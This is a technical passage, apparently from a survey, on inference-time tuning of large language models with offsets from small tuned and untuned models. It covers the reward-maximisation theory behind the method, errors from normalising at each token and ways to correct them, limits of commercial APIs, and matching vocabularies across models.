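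The theorem guarantees that a reward exists for every pair, but it does not show that this reward reflects anything in the training data. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) therefore relies on the theorem too heavily. It cites the theorem as grounds for calling its experiments theoretically well founded, on the view that models tuned by imitation or direct preference optimisation implicitly learn a reward embedded in their training data.

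*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) offers a more substantial argument for including imitation. It derives ordinary supervised fine-tuning as a special case of implicit reward learning in which the KL term is absent, and it reports that lower learning rates, which make each training step smaller, significantly improve the results. On this account, imitation involves a reward, but its training objective does not penalise moving away from the base model, so a model tuned this way has no β of its own for the large model to match.

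The objection is correct about what this interpretation can show. Interpreting the result as KL-regularised reward maximisation describes what the formula computes, but using the formula needs a separate justification.

### The assumption about the large model

The claim that could turn out to be false concerns a model that nobody has trained. Let P_LT be the distribution the large model would have after the same tuning as the small one. The method assumes that

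log P_LT(y) − log P_L(y) = log P_T(y) − log P_B(y) + c,

where c is the same for every output given the prompt. This is the substitution that Hayase and colleagues describe, with the small model's shift standing in for the large one's. Anyone able to tune the large model can test the assumption by comparing the two sides.

The stronger result gives a reason to expect the assumption to hold after reinforcement learning. If both models reached the exact optimum for the same reward at the same β, their shifts would be equal up to the constant. For imitation, assuming perfect training gives a reason to doubt the assumption. As Korbak and colleagues note, supervised training minimises the divergence between the training data's distribution and the model's. If both models matched the data perfectly, they would end with the same distribution, but they started from different ones, so their shifts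 would differ.

In the three-token example, suppose the small tuned model's probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 exactly match the proportions in the data. A large model that imitated the data perfectly would end at the same probabilities, but the formula gives 0.255, 0.638 and 0.106. In practice, imitation stops well short of a perfect match, and a tuned model keeps much of what its base model knew, so the assumption may still be a fair approximation. However, the theory gives a reason for the assumption under reinforcement learning, but not under imitation.

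*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses a weak model's implicit reward to guide a search over a strong model's outputs. It explicitly assumes that the weak model's distributions, both before and after alignment, are proportional to the strong model's raised to some fixed power. The weak model's implicit reward is then proportional to the strong model's, with an error term for any departure from this ideal. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because the method only needs the two models' shifts to agree. Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so the assumption requires the weak base model to rank every output as the strong one does. The small base model in the Yo-Yo Ma example doesn't do this, because it can't tell the two cities apart, but the method still works there.

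Chijiwa and colleagues prove a bound that requires no assumption about a large tuned model. If the new base model's distribution is within a small divergence ε of the old one's, and no output's exponentiated reward is too many times the average, then the steered distribution is within roughly √ε of the original tuned one. This is reassuring when moving to a minor update of the same model, but less useful for up-scaling, where the aim is to benefit from a base model that differs substantially from the small one. The bound also measures closeness to the old tuned model, not to a directly tuned version of the new one.

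### What the reading is good for

Under this reading, the strength α determines the size of the KL penalty. Multiplying the offset by α replaces exp(r/β) with exp(αr/β), which gives the solution for the same reward with a penalty of β/α. A strength of 2 therefore halves the penalty for moving away from the large base model, and a strength of 0.5 doubles it. In the example, raising the strength from 1 to 2 increases B's probability from 0.638 to 0.860. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a smaller penalty makes the output less diverse and increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. The notation in *From r to Q* can be confusing because β is the strength in its discussion of proxy-tuning but the KL penalty elsewhere, and the two have opposite effects.

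Viewing tuning as reward maximisation also gives a way to combine several kinds of tuning, since a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward. Mitchell and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to tune one copy of Llama 2 7B only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness. These aims conflict when, for instance, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars. During generation, they weighted the helpfulness offset by λ and the harmlessness offset by 1 − λ. Varying λ from 0 to 1 produced a smooth range of compromises without retraining. Applying the same mixture to Llama 2 70B gave better combinations of the two qualities, with GPT-4 as the judge. If both small models were exact optima at the same β, the mixture over whole answers would be the exact optimum for the weighted average of their rewards.

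*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the same derivation to flow models, which generate samples such as images by gradually transforming random noise and have no list of tokens to score. The paper multiplies a large model's density by the ratio of a small model's densities after and before reinforcement learning, treating the log of that ratio as the reward divided by β. Taking the gradient of the log turns this product into a sum, so the large model's prediction at each step gains the difference between the small model's predictions after and before tuning. Because the offset is a reward, it doesn't have to come from a pair of models. Chijiwa and colleagues could therefore train a single network to output it directly.

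## Where the theory is exact and where it is an approximation

The method matches perfect reinforcement learning on the large model when probabilities are normalised over complete responses. The decoding loop instead normalises at every token, so the two procedures generally give different distributions over text, even when the small tuned model is exactly optimal.

### Two normalisers

For a complete response y, the exact solution P_exact(y) is the same product as before, P_L(y) · P_T(y) / P_B(y), divided by a normaliser Z, which is the sum of that product over every text the models could produce. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute this sum. Mitchell and colleagues target this distribution but sample with what they call a "per-timestep approximation" of Z. If h is the prompt and the answer so far, the loop's normaliser at that step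 is Z(h), which sums over only the possible next tokens.

Both parts of the objective can be written as sums over tokens. The implicit reward for a response is the sum of its tokens' offsets, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. For the KL penalty, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes that the expected sum of the token-level divergences equals the divergence between whole sequences, as long as the expectation covers complete texts from the same distribution. The choice of tokens can't be separated in this way, because each token affects which offsets are available later. The loop finds the best balance between offset and penalty for the current token only.

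The exact solution takes this into account. After the text h, its probability for the next token a is proportional to

P_L(a | h) · [P_T(a | h) / P_B(a | h)] · F(h, a).

The last factor, F, is the continuation weight. It is the average of the ratio P_T/P_B for the rest of the response, taken over every way the large base model could continue the text after *a*. The loop uses the first two factors and leaves out F.

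### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens and the first is A or B. The large base model gives each a probability of 0.5. The two small models agree with each other at this step, so the offset is zero. After A, the invented probabilities are:

| Second token, after A | X | Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Small base model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Small tuned model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
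| Ratio, small tuned to small base | 1.8 | 0.2 | |
| Weight, large base times ratio | 1.62 | 0.02 | 1.64 |

After B, tuning changed nothing, so the ratios are all 1 and the weights sum to 1. The continuation weight is therefore 1 for B, compared with 1.64 for A. The exact solution multiplies each continuation weight by 0.5, giving 0.82 for A and 0.5 for B, so it starts with A 62% of the time (0.82/1.32). The loop's offset is zero at the first step, so it starts with A 50% of the time.

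The two procedures give the same probabilities for the second token. After A, both give X a probability of 1.62/1.64, or 98.8%. The last token of a response has no continuation, so the loop's probabilities for it are always exact, given the text before it. With β at 1, the exact solution scores log 1.32, or 0.278, on the KL-regularised objective, and the loop scores 0.247. The difference of about 0.03 equals the KL divergence of the loop's distribution from the exact one.

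The error depends on the large model. If it gives X a probability of 0.5 after A, as the small base model does, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. They sum to 1, and both procedures start with A half the time. If the large model gives X a probability of 0.1, the weights sum to 0.36, and the exact solution starts with A 26% of the time. The loop starts with A 50% of the time in all three cases.

Greedy decoding doesn't avoid the problem. If the large base model in the table started with A at 0.45 and B at 0.55, the exact solution would favour A, at 0.57, but greedy decoding would choose B every time.

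### When the two agree

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, a method for combining several tuned models, give the exact relation between the two distributions. In the notation used here, it is

P_exact(y) = P_loop(y) · Z(h₁) · Z(h₂) · … · Z(h_T) / Z,

where h₁ to h_T are the texts before each token of the response. The distributions are equal when the product of the per-token normalisers is the same for every complete response. Put differently, at every point in the text, all the possible next tokens must have the same continuation weight. In the example the product is 1.64 for responses that start with A and 1 for those that start with B.

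This always holds for one-token answers, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, a little algebra shows which steps cause trouble:

Z(h) − 1 = Σ [P_L(a | h) − P_B(a | h)] · [P_T(a | h) / P_B(a | h) − 1].

The right side is zero at any step where tuning left the small model's predictions unchanged or the two base models agree. The normaliser can therefore differ from 1 only at the remaining steps, which are unfortunately the ones up-scaling is meant for.

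The normaliser can be exactly 1 even when the base models disagree and tuning changes some probabilities more than others. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the base models disagree about the city and tuning suppresses the birth year, but the terms cancel because tuning raised the probability of both cities by the same factor and the base models gave the year the same probability. The normaliser exceeds 1 when the large base model gives more probability than the small one to the tokens that tuning favours.

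A strength other than 1 introduces a separate error, even when the two base models are identical. If the small base model from the table replaces the large one and the strength is 2, the weights after A are 0.5 × 1.8² and 0.5 × 0.2², which again sum to 1.64.

The loop already computes Z(h) at each step, so anyone running it can check for this error by summing log Z(h) over each of several responses to the same prompt and comparing the totals. If the totals for all possible responses fell within a range of width d, the divergence between the two distributions would be at most d. The check requires log-probabilities rather than raw logits, because the constants by which they differ do not cancel between responses.

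### The offset as an advantage

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning's standard terms for sequential decisions to tokens. The state s is the prompt plus the answer so far. An action a is the choice of the next token, which is then appended to the text. The value V(s) is the highest expected total of rewards minus KL penalties that any model could achieve from that state to the end of the response. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the reward for choosing a in state s plus the value of the state that follows.

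The value is zero at the end of a response. Before that, it is a kind of average over the reference model's next tokens:

V(s) = β log Σ P_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β).

The optimal model P\* then satisfies

β log [P\*(a | s) / P_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The right side is the advantage of token a, which measures how much better the token is than the state's overall value. Rafailov and colleagues include the term β log P_ref in their Q, but their equation for proxy-tuning, which replaces the log-ratio with Q minus V, is correct only if Q excludes that term, as it does here.

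On this account, the loop seems less short-sighted, because if the small tuned model is an exact optimum, its offset at each token already reflects future reward. A small model rewarded only for a correct final answer can still learn to raise the probability of the first line of working, because that line leads to states with higher value.

But the offset depends on how the small model would continue the text, and the large model may continue it differently. In the two-token example, suppose the reward arrives at the end and is log 1.8 for A then X, log 0.2 for A then Y, and zero for anything starting with B. The small base model follows A with X half the time, so its value after A is log(0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is zero, the same as after B. The advantage of A is therefore zero for the small model. The large base model follows A with X nine times in ten, so its value after A is log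 1.64, or 0.495, and its value at the start is log 1.32, or 0.278. The correct offsets for the large model are therefore 0.217 for A and −0.278 for B, which would raise its probability of A from 50% to 62%.

The same thing could happen with real skills. Suppose a small model usually makes a mistake somewhere in a long calculation. Reinforcement learning might teach it to give a short guess instead, which would be the better policy for a model of its ability. The resulting offset would steer a large model away from starting the calculation, even if the large model could finish it correctly.

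Computing the correct advantage for the large model would require information about that model's own continuations. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the equivalent point about training. Given exact advantages, one can compute a token-level normaliser from the possible next tokens alone, but computing the advantages requires continuations from the model that generates the text.

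### How large the error is

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give an example where normalising at each token produces badly wrong probabilities. They ran GPT-2 on two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities from the two, which should favour people who are both physicists and authors. They scored 200 completions using both the per-token product and the product for the completed text. The per-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a likely next word under both prompts, and the per-token product does not account for what can follow it.

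As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores correlated with these scores at 0.958, and the per-token scores at 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The mechanism carries over to inference-time tuning, but the numbers don't, because they come from one pair of prompts on an old model and the product contains no subtraction.

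Hamidieh and colleagues measured the error for sums of offsets and found it much smaller. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-0.6B on 20 simple properties of text, such as readability and vocabulary diversity. They then added weighted offsets from two, four or eight of these copies to the untuned model's predictions. For each combination, they drew 64 responses of up to 96 tokens to each of 16 prompts. They weighted each response by the product of its normalisers to estimate the exact distribution.

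| Tuned models combined | Strength | KL, loop from exact | Change in reward from using exact | Distance from direct training: loop | Distance from direct training: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

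The divergences are per response, and the reward changes are in standard deviations. The last two columns compare each distribution with a model trained directly on the combined reward with reinforcement learning. In these columns, 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the distribution is no closer to that model than the untuned model is.

The two distributions clearly differ, and the gap grows with strength and the number of models. The exact distribution earned almost the same reward as the loop, but it was further from the directly trained model in all six settings. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that normalising at each token isn't what limits their method on these rewards. One possible reason is that their tuned models were not exact optima, in which case combining the models' offsets exactly does not give the exact optimum for the combined reward either.

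These results are only partly reassuring. All the models are the same size, so the experiment doesn't test a large model whose continuations differ from the small ones'. The results also concern readability and vocabulary diversity, which build up gradually over a text, so they may not carry over to tasks such as proofs, where the first line can decide whether the rest succeeds. In the last row, the weights were so uneven that the 64 responses carried about as much information as seven equally weighted ones, so that estimate is rough. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of this error, or a bound on it, for a small pair steering a larger model.

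### Correcting the weights with several samples

The relation that Hamidieh and colleagues used for measurement also provides a way to correct the approximation. The loop generates several responses, and one is chosen with probability proportional to the product of its normalisers. With enough responses, the choice follows the exact distribution. But the number required grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the exact distribution from the one that supplies the samples, according to a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that Chan and colleagues cite. A divergence of 3 requires roughly 20 responses, and a divergence of 30 requires roughly ten trillion.

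Sequential Monte Carlo makes the correction as the text grows. It runs several partial responses, called particles, side by side, and gives each a weight. Applied to inference-time tuning, each step would go as follows:

1. Compute the combined distribution for each particle and multiply the particle's weight by the normaliser Z(h).
2. If a few particles now hold most of the weight, resample. Draw a new set in proportion to the weights, so that heavy particles multiply and light ones tend to disappear, and then make the weights equal.
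3. Extend each particle by one token from its combined distribution.

In the two-token example, 100 particles would split about evenly between A and B. At the second step, each of the 50 that began with A would have a weight of 1.64, and each of the others a weight of 1. The particles that began with A would then hold 82 of the total weight of 132, which is the correct 62%.

Chan and colleagues show that the procedure converges on the exact distribution as the number of particles grows. They tested it with 10 particles on combinations of two prompts or two models, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4. The tasks included database queries, school arithmetic and sorting words. For products of probabilities, accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation to the whole-text distribution was closer, which is some evidence that the correction is worth making.

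Their definition of a combination includes P_L · P_T / P_B if its total over all texts is finite, but they did not test a combination with division. Division might well make the weights less stable, since a single extreme ratio, like the one behind "NetMessage" in contrastive decoding, could give one particle nearly all the weight. Ten particles also require ten times as many model runs for each token, before any savings from running them in parallel.

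### Learning the continuation weight

A trained network can estimate the missing factor instead. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, by Mudgal and colleagues (2023), uses a learned value function for this. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (2022) trains an auxiliary network to estimate, from any partial text, the probability that the finished text will meet a given requirement. During generation, the method multiplies each candidate token's probability by the ratio of the estimate after that token to the estimate before it.

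The paper also gives a guarantee on error, which the basic loop lacks. A lemma bounds the error over whole sequences if the learned estimate stays within a fixed factor of the true value for every partial text. The paper concludes that the error does not accumulate along the sequence.

For inference-time tuning, the network would have to learn the continuation weight under the large base model. This would require generating many responses with the large model and retraining the network for each new large model, which would remove much of the method's appeal. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that learning a value function from scratch can be as hard as fine-tuning a large model.

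### Searching over partial responses

Zhou and colleagues use the small pair as the value function. Summing the advantage equation over the tokens of an unfinished response cancels the intermediate values. If there is no reward until the end, this leaves the response's current value minus the value at the start. The sum of the offsets so far is therefore an estimate of how well the response will turn out.

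The search keeps W partial responses and uses the unaltered large model to generate K continuations of each, L tokens long. It then scores all the extended responses by their summed offsets, keeps the best W, and repeats until the responses are complete. The values still come from the small pair, but they now apply to text the large model has written, so each selection takes into account L tokens of the large model's own continuation. Because the small models only score finished chunks, they can use a different vocabulary from the large model's.

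The search does not sample from the exact solution. In the two-token example, if we drew four complete responses from the large model and kept the best, that response would start with A about 91% of the time, compared with 62% under the exact solution. The search stays close to the large model only because it draws a limited number of samples.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, Zhou and colleagues steered chat models that had already gone through tuning. They used two pairs of 7B models, Zephyr and Tulu, each consisting of a model before and after direct preference optimisation. The scores are percentages of wins against GPT-4 Turbo, which also served as the judge, after a correction for length:

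| Large model | Small pair | Large model alone | Per-token loop | Best of N | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | Zephyr | 10.08 | 9.05 | 13.11 | 13.65 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Zephyr | 16.18 | 15.54 | 17.57 | 19.10 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Tulu | 10.08 | 10.07 | 11.60 | 13.16 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Tulu | 16.18 | 16.58 | 16.73 | 19.04 |

"Best of N" takes complete responses from the unaltered large model and keeps the one with the highest summed offset. It used as many parallel samples as the search, 16 for the 7B model and 4 for the 70B model. The loop barely helped, even at the best of the four strengths tried, but the same pairs of small models improved results when they ranked longer stretches of text.

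Looking ahead probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the loop wrote one response while the other methods chose among several. Comparing search with best of N is a fairer test of searching during generation. Search's advantage there is 0.5 to 2.3 points, and with 805 prompts the smaller differences could be chance. With the Tulu pair and the 70B model, both of the separate reward models that Zhou and colleagues used as additional judges scored the loop higher than search, which is an exception to their claim that search won on every measure.

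Their smaller experiments suggest that looking ahead helps more with summaries than with film reviews. They tuned a GPT-2 with 124 million weights to write positive film reviews or to summarise Reddit posts, then used it to steer models of up to 8 billion weights. The search beat the loop at summarising. For film reviews, the loop did better wherever the models shared a vocabulary, although it used the best of five strengths while the search used fixed settings. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a positive review mostly needs changes to single words, such as "love" for "hate", whereas a summary needs changes to longer passages. This fits the search results, in which short chunks worked best for reviews and chunks of intermediate length for summaries.

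More search can make responses worse, because it also exploits errors in the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues ran beam search on their summarising model. Beam search keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable, which in their account is equivalent to searching for high reward. With five beams, the win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15%. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became far longer.

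## What the method needs before it can run

To run the loop, the user needs to read the large base model's score for every token, give it a partial answer to continue, and match its vocabulary to that of a suitable pair of small models. An open model on the user's own hardware meets the first two conditions, but a model behind a company's interface may meet neither.

| Requirement | What happens without it | What can be done |
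|---|---|---|
| Scores for the whole vocabulary at every step | The offset can't promote tokens whose scores are missing | Limit the task to a few known answers, or use a bias setting |
| A way to continue a partial answer | Only the first token can be steered | Ask for one-token answers |
| One vocabulary for all three models | The sum mixes scores for different pieces of text | Combine the models byte by byte |
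| The small base model that the tuned one came from | The offset includes differences unrelated to tuning | Tune a released model further, or use another developer's pair |
| A small model tuned for the job | There is no tuning to transfer | Train one on examples of the task |

### Scores for the whole vocabulary

Commercial APIs usually return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. The formula still gives the right odds between the tokens on the list, but it can't choose any others. In the three-token example, a list containing only A and B gives them probabilities of 0.286 and 0.714. B is still 2.5 times as likely as A, but C can't be chosen. If the list contained only A, the loop would have to choose A, although the full method prefers B.

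Liu and colleagues tested the method under this restriction with GPT-3.5, whose interface returned the top five log-probabilities. They wanted to update the model's knowledge, because its training data reportedly stopped in September 2021. They used 3,531 questions that news sites had published between June 2022 and December 2023. The questions were multiple-choice, so only the tokens A, B, C and D mattered. The small base model was Llama 2 7B, and the small tuned model was a copy trained further on ten articles retrieved for each question. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 have different vocabularies, but the four answer letters are easy to match between them.

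The offset raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or by about 80 questions, even though both small models were much weaker than GPT-3.5. Training on the articles had raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, so roughly a quarter of that gain carried over. However, Liu and colleagues found the articles by searching for the test questions, to save computation. A small model trained on general news would probably have learned fewer of the answers.

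They kept to one-token answers partly because of the top-five limit and partly because the interface could not continue a partial reply. It always began a new conversational turn, so the loop could not get past the first token.

### What company interfaces return in 2026

According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's chat interface, OpenAI can return log-probabilities for the output tokens. A setting called logit bias adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. The availability of these settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

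Google has a similar arrangement. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, describes a setting on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, that returns scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. LangChain, which maintains a software library for building on such models, says the setting allows 1 to 20 candidates. A user on Google's developer forum reported that the company's newer interface seemed not to offer these scores (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

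Twenty candidates are better than five, but fewer than the 100 that OpenAI returned when *DExperts* steered GPT-3. None of these documented settings returns the whole vocabulary, so for now the full method is mainly for open models.

The logit-bias setting may be a way around this, because a provider that accepts a bias performs the loop's addition on its own machines. A user could compute the offset from the small pair, send it as the bias, request one token and repeat, without seeing the large model's scores. The interface would still have to continue partial answers and accept biases for enough tokens. Precision could also be a problem, because OpenAI's documentation for at least one client library lists the bias values as integers. The offsets of −0.916 and 0.693 in the three-token example would be rounded to −1 and 1.

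### Learning one bias for every step

In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) do not use the pair of small models. They learn one number for each token in the vocabulary and add the same numbers to the model's logits at every step, regardless of the preceding text.

They start from the same objective, KL-regularised reward maximisation. Its exact solution corrects each token's logit by the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over the large model's possible continuations. That correction depends on the context, so they approximate it with an average over prompts and positions:

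1. Have the model answer a set of training prompts, and score each answer.
2. Pick random positions in the answers and record the probability the model gave to the token it chose there.
3. For each recorded token, divide the answer's exponentiated reward by that probability. This stops common tokens from scoring highly just because they are common.
4. For each vocabulary token, add up its results and divide by the total number of positions. Add a small constant, which steadies the estimates for rare tokens, and take the logarithm.

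Suppose inserting token X at a random point leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, and inserting token Y does 30% of the time. With a reward based only on correctness, and ignoring the small constant, their biases differ by log 2, which doubles the ratio of X's probability to Y's at each step. Learning the biases requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, far less than the loop needs.

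The gains were modest. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy on 5,000 competition mathematics problems rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test set had only 45 questions, so the gain was from 10 correct answers to 13. Reinforcement learning on a small set of added weights got 14 right. In a separate experiment that rewarded brevity, the biases cut the average length of the mathematics answers from 941 tokens to 864, while reinforcement learning cut it to 466.

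The biases learned for accuracy mainly promoted tokens for layout, digits and stopping, and suppressed tokens that led the model to restate the question or write a tutorial. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed bias cannot favour one calculation in one problem and a different calculation in the next, so it suits formatting and length better than new skills. The team applied the biases to open models through vLLM, a program for serving models, and so did not test whether a company's interface would accept all 128,000 values.

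### Tuning the small model with few calls to the large one

Limited access to the large model can also affect how the small model is trained. Plain proxy-tuning trains the small model alone and combines it with the large model only at inference. Consistent proxy tuning uses the combined prediction during training too. For each training example, it adds the large model's logits to those of the small model being trained, subtracts the small base model's logits, and adjusts the small model to make the combined prediction correct. The small model learns to correct the mistakes that remain in that prediction, but each training example requires the large model's logits.

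*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of those calls with estimates. The method first selects a small, varied set of training examples, skipping any whose input or small-model output is too similar to that of one already chosen. It queries the large model on this set and fits a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts values from a few known points and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. During training, it supplies estimates of the large model's logits, and the large model is queried only when the uncertainty is high.

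They tested this on eleven classification and multiple-choice datasets. The figures are average accuracy in per cent:

| Small and large models | Small tuned model alone | Large model untuned | Plain proxy-tuning | Trained in the sum, all calls | Trained in the sum, few calls | Large model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B | 85.33 | 55.92 | 84.92 | 86.41 | 86.85 | 88.58 |
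| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, v0.2 | 87.53 | 77.22 | 81.85 | 86.75 | 87.16 | 90.38 |
| Qwen3 8B, 14B | 90.81 | 84.86 | 84.03 | 91.76 | 92.10 | 92.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, 32B | 90.81 | 79.26 | 87.46 | 92.75 | 92.53 | 94.08 |

The version with few calls used 1.38% to 1.58% of the calls the full version needed, with similar accuracy. Xie and colleagues emphasise the rise from 55.92% to 86.85% for Llama 2, but the fully fine-tuned 7B model achieves most of that gain without the large model, scoring 85.33%. Training in the sum with few calls beats the small tuned model in three of the four families, by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Plain proxy-tuning scores lower than the small tuned model in all four, and for Qwen3 it scores lower than even the untuned large model. Someone with a classification task and two models of similar size should therefore try the small tuned model by itself first.

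It is also unclear how much the small model learns from the large one. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, performance held up when the Gaussian process was fitted to the large model's output for only 2 of 8,551 training examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process captures the broad structure of the large model's predictions and that its errors may help prevent overfitting. Alternatively, the large model's predictions on individual examples may contribute little on this task.

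They also tried a private model, Qwen-Plus, through an interface that returned the top five log-probabilities. In the task, RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and careful prompting almost always kept "yes" and "no" among the five. Building the Gaussian process took 31 calls. With a tuned Qwen3 14B as the small model, accuracy rose from 90.91% to 93.45%, or 7 more correct answers out of 275. The tuned 14B model alone scored 92.36%, only 3 fewer correct answers than the combination. As with GPT-3.5, each answer was a single choice, so the result does not show that the method works for longer text.

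The method reduces calls to the large model only during training, since generating each answer afterwards still requires the large model's scores. Training the small model inside the sum also fits it to one large model, which may make it less useful for steering another.

### A shared vocabulary

A model's tokeniser determines which piece of text each position in its list of logits stands for. If two models use different tokenisers, position 500 might stand for "ing" in one and "7" in the other, so adding their logits would combine scores for unrelated pieces of text.

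Matching tokens by spelling solves only part of the problem. One vocabulary might have "Canberra" as a single token, while another splits it into "Can" and "berra". Both may contain "Can", but its probability includes the chance that the word is Canberra only in the second vocabulary. Hayase and colleagues report that OLMo 2 1B gives the token " world" a probability of about 3% after "Hello", but gives "ld" only about 0.05% after "Hello wor", although the word is then nearly complete. The model's tokeniser never splits "world" there, so that sequence never appeared in its training data.

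The small models can come from a different family from the large one if all three share a vocabulary. Liu and colleagues point out that developers often publish the tokenisers of private models, including GPT-4, so outsiders can check whether the vocabularies match. The check should compare them entry by entry, because two vocabularies of the same size can still differ.

### Combining models byte by byte

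When the vocabularies differ, Hayase and colleagues' ByteSampler (June 2025) converts each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. Computers store text as bytes, usually one for an English letter and three for a Chinese character. There are only 256 possible bytes, and they are the same for every model.

To find the probability of the next byte, the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with it. Suppose the large base model gives "Canberra" 0.5, "Cairns" 0.1 and "Sydney" 0.4. The next byte is then C with probability 0.6 and S with probability 0.4. The small models might use the tokens "Can", "Ca" and "Syd" instead, but their probabilities add up in the same way:

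| Next byte | C | S |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Small base model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Small tuned model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Combined | 0.771 | 0.229 |

The usual formula gives the combined row. If the loop chooses C, each model keeps only the tokens that begin with C and uses them to compute the next byte.

As the text grows, it will often end partway through a token. ByteSampler handles this by keeping a tree for each model, containing every token sequence that covers the text so far and that the model's tokeniser could produce. For each possible next byte, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with that byte. The tree stays small because tokenisation is settled except near the end of the text. The conversion loses little accuracy. On English text, OLMo 2 1B needed 0.87 bits per character to predict the next character through ByteSampler, compared with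 0.85 in its ordinary form (lower is better).

Hayase and colleagues used the method to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 1B:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned OLMo 2 1B | Steered Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (accuracy, %) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

They write that the steered model consistently outperforms both others, but on AlpacaEval 2 it only ties with the small tuned model. The arithmetic result, on GSM8K, is the most persuasive. Each model alone solved about half the problems, and the combination solved more than three-quarters. The MMLU gain is harder to interpret, because the base model's 27.8% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama 3.0 8B, a close relative, scored 66.7% in tests by Lin and colleagues. In this evaluation, the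 prompt asked for reasoning before the answer and gave no examples, which a base model may handle badly. The offset may mainly have helped Llama use knowledge it already had.

ByteSampler works with tokenisers based on byte-pair encoding, which most current open models use, but not with Unigram or WordPiece tokenisers. It needs each model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't solve the problem of restricted interfaces. The small models must also provide probabilities rather than raw logits, because the method adds up probabilities. Generating text one byte at a time is also slower.

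Some methods for combining models keep only the tokens that the vocabularies share. Others sample from the union of the vocabularies, or map tokens between them by spelling or by the models' internal features. Hayase and colleagues caution that all of these may distort the output. Keeping only shared tokens also prevents the offset from promoting any token that one of the models lacks.

Developers can also give a model a new tokeniser, usually with some further training. For inference-time tuning, they could switch the two small models to the large model's tokeniser and leave the large model unchanged. Zhou and colleagues' search method doesn't require a shared vocabulary.

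### The right small base model

The small base model should be the exact model from which the tuned one was made. If someone uses another model, with distribution P_X, the offset becomes

log P_T(y) − log P_X(y) = [log P_T(y) − log P_B(y)] + [log P_B(y) − log P_X(y)].

The first bracket is the effect of tuning. The second is the difference between two untuned models, which may have learned from different data.

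In the three-token example, the correct small base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If someone substitutes a model that gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the ratios become 0.667, 2 and 0.5, and the combined probabilities are 0.381, 0.571 and 0.048. Tuning did not change the small model's probability for C, yet the steered model gives C less than half the probability it had in the large base model. The output might still look fluent, so this mistake could be hard to spot.

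When a model has gone through several stages of training, the offset includes only the stages that came after the model being subtracted. Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 with CodeLlama 7B Python, which was made by training Llama 2 7B on general code and then specialising it in Python. They subtracted Llama 2 7B, so the offset included both stages. Subtracting the general code model would have left only the Python stage. Similarly, the offset between models from before and after preference training includes only the effects of that training, not the instruction-following learned earlier.

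### Ready-made pairs or new tuning

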